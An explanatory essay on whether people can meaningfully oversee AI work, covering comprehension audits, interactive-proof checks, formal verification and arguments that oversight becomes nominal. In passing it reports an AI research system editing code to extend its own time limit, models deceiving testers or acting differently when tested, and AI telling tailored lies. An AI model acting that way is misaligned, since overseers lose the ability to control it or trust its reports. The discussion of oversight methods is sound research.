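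For an employer, how quickly overseers lose understanding mainly affects how often to test them. A yearly test would probably catch a slow decline in time, but an overseer whose understanding collapses might pass in January and be unfit by June.

When overseers cannot meet the threshold, Lin and colleagues suggest that an organisation redesign the way people work with the AI, change the scope of the human role, or reassign responsibility to someone with the necessary understanding. If a radiologist kept missing bleeds that a head-scan tool had not marked, for example, the hospital could hide the tool's marks until she had recorded her own reading. It could also add a second reader, or move the final decision to a more experienced colleague. On this view, the hospital should not leave her in place and hold her responsible for errors she could not have caught.

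### Comprehension audits

The threshold does not specify who would do the testing or what would happen to those who fail. Bodkin and colleagues answer both questions for companies that develop the most advanced AI. In a comprehension audit, independent experts question a team about a piece of its own research and grade what its members understand. Other proposed AI audits examine systems, documents and procedures instead.

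An audit examines a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment or a new training method. A contribution may include hundreds of AI agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, however much of it AI did.

Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team that produces much more code while its members comment on less of it. They study the work before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles the oral defence of a doctoral thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to produce answers. Between them, they must be able to explain every important aspect to the required depth:

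| Depth | What it covers | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and how the team reached its decisions | Thorough answers, including how the work can fail |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results | Good knowledge and proper care |
| Limited | The inside of the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry in general understands |

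The last row exempts what may be the most important thing to understand. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every leading AI company has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing, because developers train these models rather than write their behaviour line by line. A team could therefore pass an audit without knowing why its model deceives testers. Without the exemption, every team would fail and the results would be uninformative. The standard would at least rise automatically as the industry learned more.

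Auditors give one of three grades. A team passes if it shows acceptable understanding throughout. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if the gap is in a less important part or arose because a colleague left. It fails if it lacks even one critical piece of knowledge or shows a general pattern of poor understanding. Until auditors confirm that a failed team has fixed the problem, the team must stop developing the contribution, and the company may not use it internally or release anything that depends on it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. A team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

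Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which they had an AI model draft. In one, a team has built a program that runs training experiments and automatically promotes the best result for other teams to use. The team's leader describes the program well, but when an auditor asks what happens to an experiment that stops early, he wrongly answers that the program leaves it out of the ranking. The code actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments, so an unfinished experiment could win. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened, and the team fails. Only the auditor's follow-up question exposed the gap, since the company's routine quality measures had shown nothing wrong and the team had answered the general questions correctly.

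In the other case, an engineer repeats a test after getting a strange result, discards the first run and admits that he can't justify doing so. His reasoning is flawed, but he passes because he understands what he did and can discuss the flaw. The audit therefore tests understanding rather than good science, and a company would still need another way to check whether the work was right.

### How many audits are enough?

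The audits are meant to detect a general loss of understanding across a company, for which a modest random sample can be enough. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. One randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one failure with probability p, auditors need (1 − f)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − p, which gives:

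n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f), rounded up

If 25% of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding one, n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) = 16.01, so they need 17 audits. Lower failure rates take many more:

| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognised only half, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and they would need 35 audits for the same 99% chance. The formula also assumes that the results are independent, but contributions from one team tend to pass or fail together, so auditing several of them reveals less about the rest of the company.

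Even if all 17 audits end in a pass, the company can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 16%. The audits would also probably miss a single dangerous contribution. If the company produced 1,000 contributions in a quarter, 17 random audits would have less than a 2% chance of including any particular one, so auditors would have to deliberately choose the riskiest work.

### Would it work inside an AI company?

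People may be unable to keep up with the amount of work AI produces. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers who use AI coding agents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents' code. A comprehension audit does not require anyone to have read every line, and the auditors examine only a sample. But the team doesn't know which contribution they will choose, so it has to understand all of its important work. This would limit the pace of research to what people can follow. Bodkin and colleagues would accept that limit, but a company that uses AI to go faster may not. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise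 and approve work without understanding it.

A team might also cram before an audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose giving short notice, asking unexpected follow-up questions and requiring people to say if they learned an answer after finishing the work. They do not specify how short the notice should be, and an auditor can't directly observe what somebody knew three months ago. Records from the time would help, although an AI may have written those too. Some cramming would be welcome, because the prospect of an audit is meant to make researchers study the AI's work before approving it.

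Audits could also turn researchers into scapegoats. The proposal forbids punishing individuals for a poor result, makes a manager or executive responsible for fixing the problem, and requires only knowledge that the team could reasonably have. That is fairer than most forms of oversight, which hold a person responsible without checking whether they could do the job. Still, everyone at the meeting will know who could not answer, and a rule against retaliation may not protect that person's reputation when a release is late.

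Competitive pressure is harder to deal with. A company that stops work after a failed audit may fall behind a rival that doesn't hold them, and auditors who depend on the company for income or access have a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues recommend outside auditors whom the company does not choose, public reports and, eventually, a legal requirement. The auditors would need months of access to code, staff and internal documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, describes four levels of auditing, from brief audits of a system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception, and this access corresponds to level AAL-2. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. Until a law requires the audits, a company could drop them when they became inconvenient.

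No company has yet tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one in ten contributions would fail. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time (roughly 45 hours per audit) and 150 hours of the company's. Two auditors would grade each team independently, and the pilot would count as a success on this measure if they agreed at least 90% of the time. Failing an audit would not stop any work during the pilot.

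Two auditors could agree and both be wrong, so their agreement would show only that the grading is consistent. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that if the pilot found few gaps in understanding, nobody could tell whether the staff knew their work well or the audits were bad at detecting ignorance. The company could help settle this by asking a few volunteers to approve AI-written work without studying it, then checking whether auditors unaware of the arrangement failed them.

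## A sound check might replace understanding

Comprehension audits would hold AI research to a pace that people can follow. A rival view is that overseers don't need to follow the work at all if they can run a valid check on the result. For example, it takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 and 97 do, whether they came from a mathematician, an AI or a lucky guess.

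A check is sound if it rarely accepts false claims and complete if it rarely rejects true ones. An overseer with such a check still has to understand the checking procedure, but might need little knowledge of the domain and none of the system.

### Testing a prover that may be lying

Computer scientists have studied this arrangement since the 1980s as interactive proofs. A powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier doesn't trust the prover, so it asks questions that the prover could not reliably answer if the claim were false.

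In a common illustration, a man who can't tell red from green holds a ball in each hand, and a friend tells him that they differ in colour. He puts them behind his back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks her whether he did. She can always tell if the colours differ, but if the balls are identical she can only guess, and she will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, so ten correct answers give him good grounds to believe that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

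He does need to know how the test can go wrong. If he swaps the balls whenever he feels like it, she may learn his habits. If one ball has a scratch, she can follow it.

Asking an AI to explain its answer is a much weaker safeguard than a sound check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the explanation may not describe how the AI reached the answer, and that a wrong answer can come with a persuasive explanation. They propose that the person accept an AI's claim only on the basis of checks that have a known chance of exposing an error no matter how the AI replies.

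### What a passed check is worth

In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that always runs correctly. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a person who can make mistakes, and describe each check with two numbers. The first, q, is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly (1/2 in the test with the balls). The second, c, is execution reliability, a lower limit on the chance that the person carries out the check correctly.

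A check is certain to catch a false claim only if two things happen. The person has to execute it correctly, which has a probability of at least c, and the correctly executed check has to expose the error, which has a probability of at least 1 − q. A false claim therefore fails with probability at least c(1 − q), and passes with probability at most:

1 − c(1 − q)

If a perfect checker passes a false claim at most 50% of the time, someone who gets 80% of checks right could pass it up to 60% of the time. The 60% figure assumes the worst case, in which every botched check lets the false claim through.

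Repeated passes build up evidence. The reviewer starts with a score of 1 and, after each pass, divides it by the limit for that check. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim to at most 5%, the reviewer accepts only once the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20. The perfect checker reaches 32 after five passes, while the 80% checker reaches only about 13 and needs a sixth. The risk stays within 5% even if the AI adapts its answers to the reviewer's earlier questions, because the limit applies in every round whatever happened before.

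More rounds also put true claims at greater risk, because one failed check rejects a claim and a person may misread a correct answer. If the AI gives an adequate answer with probability a, a true claim is guaranteed only an (ac)ⁿ chance of surviving n checks. For the 80% checker, six checks lower that guarantee to 26%, even if the AI always answers adequately. Such a reviewer could block much good work. Under deadlines, people might repeat failed checks until they passed, and the guarantee against false claims would no longer hold.

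### Five quick checks against one full one

Zhang and colleagues work through an example in which an AI multiplies two grids of numbers, A and B, and gives a third grid, C, as the result. Each grid has 20 rows and 20 columns. The reviewer could multiply A by B and compare every entry with C, which would expose any error if done correctly.

The reviewer can instead use a shortcut that the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. The reviewer picks a random list of 20 zeros and ones, multiplies B by the list, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times the same list. If C is right, the two always match. If C has a wrong entry, at least half of the possible lists reveal it, so q is 1/2. One digit in the list multiplies the wrong entry, and switching only that digit changes the mismatch in that row, so the mismatch can be zero for at most one of the digit's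 two values.

The targets are to accept a wrong grid at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time. The reviewer has the same total effort to spend in each case:

| Review | Highest chance of accepting a wrong grid | Lowest chance of accepting a correct grid | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Four random checks | 6.5% | 92.9% | No |
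| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| Six random checks | 1.7% | 86.6% | No |

The full multiplication misses the first target because the reviewer gets it right only 93.8% of the time. Five weaker checks do better because a wrong grid must pass all of them to be accepted. Adding a sixth check spreads the reviewer's effort too thinly and creates another chance to reject a correct grid.

For five checks to meet both targets, the person has to carry out each one correctly about 98.9% of the time, or make roughly one mistake in 90. Rejecting wrong grids would take only about 90% reliability. Accepting correct grids requires the higher figure because a correct grid has to pass all five checks.

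This sets a numerical minimum for competence, which neither the EU AI Act nor the Cognitive Integrity Threshold does. An employer could test for it directly, but the test would be long. A candidate would have to complete 271 sample checks without a mistake before the employer could be 95% confident that their reliability was at least 98.9%. The samples would also have to include awkward cases, because Zhang and colleagues stress that c must hold for every answer the AI might give, including an accurate but confusingly presented one. A good average score on ordinary cases is therefore not enough.

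The 98.9% figure follows from the mathematics, but the claim that people could reach it depends on assumed values for cognitive load, meaning how much a person has to read and keep in mind during a check. No one has measured these loads in people. Zhang and colleagues set the load of the full multiplication at 0.20 and that of each short check at no more than 0.014. If the full multiplication had a load of 0.10 instead, it would meet both targets and the shortcut would have no advantage.

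Expertise also matters in their model, because it raises the chance that a person carries out a check correctly. An expert may manage a full check that a beginner could not. So even on this view, some understanding can help make a checker more reliable, as can better tools and a clearer display.

### When the error is in one place

The random check on the grids works well because a single wrong entry affects half of all the possible tests. Errors in other kinds of work can be much easier to miss.

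Suppose an AI draws up a schedule for a conference with ten sessions and says the schedule has no conflicts. Zhang and colleagues break this claim into 100 requirements, such as that two sessions with the same speaker do not overlap. The organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. Almost anyone could do this, and if the chosen requirement is violated, no answer from the AI can hide it. But if only one of the 100 requirements is violated, each check has a 99% chance of missing it. The chance that n independent checks all miss it is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299.

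That assumes the organiser makes no mistakes. An organiser who gets 90% of the comparisons right would need a schedule to pass 332 checks, and might then reject almost every schedule that has no conflicts. To accept at least 90% of good schedules after 299 checks, the organiser could make only about one mistake in 2,800 comparisons, so going through all 100 requirements once would be far easier.

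Following up suspicions doesn't strengthen the guarantee. If the organiser pursues hunches in four rounds out of five and picks at random in the fifth, the required number of passes rises to 1,663, because nobody can measure how often a hunch exposes an error. In practice, an organiser who knows the speakers might find the conflict at the second attempt, but they would be relying on the domain knowledge that the procedure was supposed to make unnecessary.

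Much AI output resembles the schedule more than the grids. One dangerous line in a large program does not affect the lines around it, so random checks can easily miss it. Random comprehension audits can miss a single dangerous contribution for the same reason.

Repeated attempts are another problem. The 5% limit applies to one review of one fixed claim. If the AI revises a rejected answer, the new review carries its own 5% risk. An AI agent can easily produce 20 versions in an afternoon. If all 20 are wrong and each has an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%.

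### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal verification avoids most of these difficulties. The prover writes an argument in Lean or a similar language such as Rocq, and a program checks all of it rather than a sample, without getting tired. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the AI try again. Even twenty failed attempts do no harm if the checker never accepts an invalid proof.

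Mathematicians have long relied on computers in this way. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites the theorem that four colours are enough for any map, whose 1976 proof depended on computer calculations. Georges Gonthier turned it into about 60,000 lines of checked proof in 2005. AI has since written far longer ones. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. At one line per second, a person would need 150 days without sleep to read it.

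In December 2026, the month after the Riemann proof, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. The model found two routes to a counterexample, and one of them has a Lean proof. The other uses mathematical tools that Kim Morrison, now a Lean developer, helped to invent, so few people could have been better placed to judge the argument by reading it. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted, but noted that this route had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" The remark was partly a joke, but Morrison then started a Lean version and invited others to point their AIs at it.

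Programmers use the same method on software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written with its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

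The starting point was fuzz testing, in which programmers feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can show only that the inputs tried were safe. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 of these test programs for inputs of up to 64 megabytes, which even a huge sample of inputs could not establish.

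Claude worked on the compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs. This means people have to take less on trust. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that a proof about compiled code holds even if the compiler, which translates programmers' code into those instructions, has bugs.

### What the person still has to understand

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. The specification problem is that someone still has to know what the statement means, whether it is the one that matters, and what it assumes.

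A programmer who wants a program to sort a list might specify only that the output must be in ascending order. An AI could then write a program that always returns an empty list and correctly prove that it meets the specification. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A person could spot this omission without being able to read any of the proof, but would have to think carefully about what sorting is.

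With real systems, it is easy to read too much into a successful check. The Lean theorem states that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false, which one counterexample is enough to prove. OpenAI's accompanying papers also argue that infinitely many spheres are counterexamples, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean did not check this claim. The successful check therefore does not establish that all six papers are correct. Confirming that the Lean statement matches the conjecture and contains no hidden assumptions is a separate task in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026).

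Claude's software proofs rule out crashes and memory errors, but a program can be wrong without crashing. For example, a login page that accepted every password would pass. The proofs also assume that a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system matches the real ones. They cover only the ways the test programs use each library, and another program may use it differently.

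Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude translate some of the company's code into formal languages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet establish whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about the technique, but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that systems described this way still have bugs.

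A proof that the 737 MAX's MCAS software did what Boeing had specified would not have prevented the crashes, because the design itself let the software push the nose down repeatedly in response to one faulty sensor. Finding that design flaw required someone who understood aircraft and asked what would happen if the sensor was wrong.

Reviewing a specification is far less work than reviewing a proof, and it may require less specialised training. *libshrincs* (2026) presents code for a digital signature scheme proposed for Bitcoin, along with security proofs written mostly by AI models. A computer has checked the proofs, so a human reviewer can concentrate on whether the definitions capture the intended scheme, whether the security property and assumptions are right, and whether the guarantee is strong enough to be useful. The developer wrote a tutorial for people who have never used Rocq,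 the language of the proofs, but these readers would still need to know what a signature scheme is supposed to prevent.

With a computer-checked proof, an overseer doesn't need to understand the AI's solution but still needs to understand the problem. This spares the overseer a lot of work when the solution is 13 million lines long, but helps less when most of the difficulty lies in stating what people want.

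### Requiring correctness and understanding separately

An institution may want its members to understand a result even after a check has shown that it is correct. The 2027 rules for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, treat understanding and correctness as separate requirements.

In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or the field. The committee worries about the number and quality of submissions, and about the talks. Researchers go to conferences partly to learn from one another, which they can't do if speakers can't answer basic questions about their own results.

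Each STOC paper therefore needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. AI may help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk and be visible on screen. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video must not correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits, so a paper with a correct proof can still be rejected if its authors don't understand it.

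The video is a fairly weak test of understanding. Reviewers do not have to watch it, and they can't ask a recording the kind of follow-up question that exposed the fictional team in Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audit. The video was due on 16 November, two weeks after STOC's deadline for papers, so authors had time to study a proof they had not understood when they submitted it. The committee would probably not mind, since it wants speakers who understand their results by the time of the conference.

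Understanding can also come much later than the proof. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson describes how Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, studied OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which tasks computers can solve even approximately. She worked on the proof with several of the field's leading specialists and an AI model, then gave talks to teach it to others. People can use the result straight away if they only need to know that the conjecture is true, but they need an explanation like hers to extend the proof's methods.

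At a company that uses AI, an engineer who only has to keep faulty code out of a product may be able to rely on a proof, but one who will have to repair or redesign the code next year needs to know how it works.

### Tasks with no reliable check

Checks can replace understanding only where a claim is definitely true or false and a person can get evidence about it. Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work, contested judgements and questions about people's preferences. An employer can check records to see whether a job applicant has the degree she lists, but no procedure can settle whether she is the best person for the job, because reasonable employers disagree about what that means.

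Some questions have a right answer but no easy way to check it. A head scan either shows a bleed or doesn't, but nobody has a short procedure that lets a person who can't read scans confirm that an AI tool is right. The check is a second reading by a radiologist, which requires the knowledge the check was meant to replace. A hospital could wait to see whether the patient gets worse, but the answer would then come too late to help the patient.

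Questioning an AI without a fixed procedure until its answers seem satisfactory can leave the questioner no better informed, even after a long exchange. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with two AI models, one defending its answers and the other free to challenge or accept them. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of a stronger model's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones, without any revision. On a harder examination it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no longer a sign that an answer was correct. People may do better or worse than this small model, as may other arrangements such as debate between AI systems.

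The most worrying gap is in checking AI systems. A developer may want to know whether a new model will behave honestly in situations nobody has tried. A proof would need a formal definition of honest behaviour, and no one has written one that covers everything a general-purpose model might do. Random tests have a known chance of exposing a fault only if the tester can draw them from the situations the model will meet in use. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it.

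Many jobs involve some questions that a simple check can settle and others that require understanding, and an organisation can separate them. If an AI proposes a hospital's staff rota, a clerk or a simple program can confirm that every shift has a qualified nurse and that nobody works two shifts at once. But it takes someone who has worked on a ward to judge whether the rota leaves it short-staffed on a difficult night.

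## Perhaps no feasible human understanding suffices

Where no reliable check exists, an organisation has to fall back on people who understand the work. Some writers think this will fail too, because advanced AI will need more understanding than people could realistically acquire. The argument has four steps, and different people supply them:

1. Supervising a system requires a model of it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued this for regulators of all kinds, from airport control towers to brains.
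2. Human capacity has a ceiling. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, holds that some AI decisions will be beyond anyone's understanding. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, had earlier shown that a regulator of fixed capacity can achieve only a limited amount of control.
3. AI has no comparable ceiling. Yampolskiy expects its intelligence to pass ours, and Bodkin and colleagues expect its output to outrun human review. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, reports a view among practitioners that human review collapses at the speed and scale of such agents.
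4. Supervision therefore becomes nominal. Somebody signs, but could not have noticed or prevented a mistake. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reached this conclusion about ordinary government software, without relying on the other three steps.

### What the theorems about regulators prove

Ashby, an English psychiatrist, derived his "law of requisite variety" from a simple game. An opponent picks a row in a table of letters, which stands for something that disturbs the system. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where the two meet is the outcome. Ashby assumed that no letter appears twice in a column, so the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes. Each response can then turn only one disturbance into the outcome the regulator wants. With nine disturbances and three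 responses, the regulator can get that outcome for at most three of the nine, and at least three different outcomes will occur. In general:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Ashby also wrote this with logarithms, as V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

An overseer who can only approve or reject an AI's work can handle many different faults with one response. If she rejects a faulty loan decision, the bank doesn't lend on the AI's word, whatever the fault was. Under Ashby's assumption she would be nearly helpless, because a system that could go wrong in 1,000 ways would leave at least 500 possible outcomes. But he also allowed for cases like hers. If a response can give the same outcome for up to k disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes is k times lower, and a single response that works against everything is enough. Principia Cybernetica Web's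 *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium, which finds food and avoids poison in a complex environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

The overseer still has to know when to reject. A radiologist has only two options with an unmarked scan, to accept it as clear or not, but may need years of training to choose well. Ashby's law concerns the number of responses, not how hard it is to choose among them, so it can't determine how much an overseer must understand.

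The overseer must also be willing to make these responses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that Ashby's law concerns what a controller will do, rather than what it can do. An overseer who trusts a system too much ever to stop it has no more control than one without a stop button.

Ashby thought the main difficulty in regulating a large system was usually the variety of the disturbances rather than the system's size, and that a regulator with limited capacity has to choose what to control. A psychotherapist, for example, may have to decide which symptoms to treat and which to neglect.

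Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. They called a regulator optimal if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible, and proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, favouring the likelier outcome would make outcomes more predictable, so the regulator is not optimal. If they lead to the same outcome, the regulator would be simpler and work equally well with only one of them.

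A "model" in this sense is just a consistent rule linking the system's states to the regulator's actions. A lock-keeper who opens a gate whenever the river passes a red mark follows such a rule, even if they know nothing about rainfall upstream. The outcomes don't have to be good, since a regulator that caused the same disaster every time would be perfectly predictable.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original good regulator theorem doesn't cover every good regulator, because some work equally well in a needlessly complicated way. They prove instead that an observer can interpret any regulator that can keep a system within acceptable limits as holding and updating beliefs about its environment. But those beliefs may be trivial, so their theorem doesn't set a minimum for what an overseer must know.

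Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes it, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must, under certain conditions, contain a copy of the process that generates them. Most overseers only need to keep harm acceptably low, and can often do this with a much cruder picture of the system.

### Decisions that nobody could understand

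Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, will make some decisions that nobody can explain in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that there will be accurate explanations that no human can completely understand. He accepts that people can fully understand simple systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses.

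He gives the example of a neural network that uses 100 facts about a mortgage applicant. An explanation that listed every fact and every weight in the network would be accurate but useless. One that mentioned only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

This is a good objection to treating the short explanation as complete, but an overseer seldom needs a complete explanation. A bank employee who wants to know whether an applicant's age changed the decision can alter the age, rerun the application and compare the results. She can do this without knowing how the other 99 facts affected the decision.

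Yampolskiy also compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing information. No method can shorten every string of N binary digits, because there are 2ᴺ of them and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings. This is correct, but it applies to all possible strings taken together, including random ones. Real data can usually be compressed because they contain patterns, and we can't tell from the counting argument whether an AI's decisions contain them too. Yampolskiy considers having an AI make only decisions it can explain, but objects that these would be worse and might be less safe. A lender might still accept a few more bad loans in return for decisions its staff can follow.

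His argument from intelligence is harder to dismiss. Adults give a five-year-old a simplified account of where babies come from because the child couldn't follow the full one, and he thinks a superintelligence would have to simplify its explanations for us in a similar way. He predicts that people won't understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. The number means little, because IQ tests rank people against one another and don't measure how difficult ideas are. But it would be surprising if human beings could understand everything.

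*On Controllability of AI* (2020) distinguishes the intelligence needed to understand an algorithm from the time or memory a computation takes. If understanding an algorithm requires a minimum level of intelligence, giving a less intelligent person longer to study it won't help.

Yampolskiy also warns that an advanced AI could tell believable lies tailored to its listener's limitations. This is probably his most serious point for oversight, because someone who can't follow the true explanation may be unable to tell it from a false one. It is a strong objection to relying on an AI's own account of its work, but a weaker one to using sound checks, which are meant to work even if the AI is lying, or to limiting what the AI can do.

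### Limiting an AI without predicting it

A company can give an AI purchasing agent a bank account with £500 and no overdraft. The agent may misread an invoice, fall for a fraud or have a motive nobody has thought of, but it can't spend more than £500. Whoever sets the limit doesn't need to predict the agent's reasoning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that people can govern AI without understanding every computation, if limited permissions and automatic checks keep its important actions within bounds that people can assess.

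This weakens the first step of the pessimistic argument. The overseer needs a model of what the system can affect, which may be far simpler than a model of how it thinks. She still has to know which effects matter, because the £500 limit doesn't stop the agent from emailing the company's price list to a competitor.

The agent must also be unable to change the limit. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe Sakana AI's 2024 test of its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research. When experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

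Limiting an AI's permissions helps least when the permitted work can itself do harm. An AI that writes hospital software needs permission to write code, and a harmful line may look like any other. If the AI can only propose changes, the person who approves them still has to spot the harmful line.

### Too difficult, too fast or too much

Pessimists often speak of AI outgrowing human oversight as if this were a single process. There are at least three ways it could happen, and they call for different remedies:

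| Limit | Why the overseer fails | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | She couldn't judge the work even with plenty of time | A tool detects tumours from patterns the eye can't see | A sound check, or a more expert overseer |
| Speed | The action takes effect before she can judge it | Flight software moves an aircraft's stabiliser within seconds | A delay before actions that nobody can reverse, or automatic limits |
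| Volume | She could judge any one item, but not all of them | AI agents write more code than people can read | More reviewers, sampling, or less output |

Suppose a company's AI agents take 5,000 actions a day and a person needs a minute to judge each one. Reviewing them all would take about 83 hours, so 11 reviewers on eight-hour shifts could do it. But if each action takes effect within a second, every review will finish too late to prevent it. And if nobody in the company can tell a good action from a bad one, hiring more people with the same ability won't help.

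The limits can also combine. Suppose a programmer has so many changes to review that she can spend only two minutes on one that takes an hour to understand. The change will seem too difficult to her, but she is short of time because of the number of changes.

Bodkin and colleagues think volume is the most immediate problem in AI research, and quote several people at AI companies whose experience supports this. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that he and his colleagues have little choice but to ask a second copy of the model Astra to read what the first has written. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

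Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. One of its employees said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Boris Cherny, who created the company's programming tool Claude Code, says Anthropic is at a stage where development is automated and people step in only to handle exceptions. He says the company is pushing towards a stage where hundreds or thousands of agents run at once and Claude starts most of them.

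These remarks are from individuals and don't measure how much code goes unread. But Bodkin and colleagues' own analysis of leading open-source AI projects is consistent with them. As the projects produced more code, people wrote fewer review comments per line, and the rate was far lower still for code from automated accounts.

A company can still avoid leaving code unread by producing less of it or hiring more reviewers. Selsam himself wrote that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of the models' work. The volume of code therefore depends partly on how fast a company chooses to work, while its difficulty does not.

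The volume of AI output may not be the first obstacle to understanding in every field. In mathematics, AI has already produced proofs that experts can confirm but cannot yet follow. That lack of understanding may be temporary, since specialists eventually worked through OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. But they could study a finished proof without a deadline, whereas an overseer may have to decide the same day.

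### When oversight becomes nominal

Green's case for pessimism doesn't depend on superintelligence. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. They include EU data protection law, which restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a Washington State law that allows some uses of facial recognition only if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review". Green found that such policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works. He concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. How well overseers perform in practice is a large question in itself, but Green also considers what follows if he is right.

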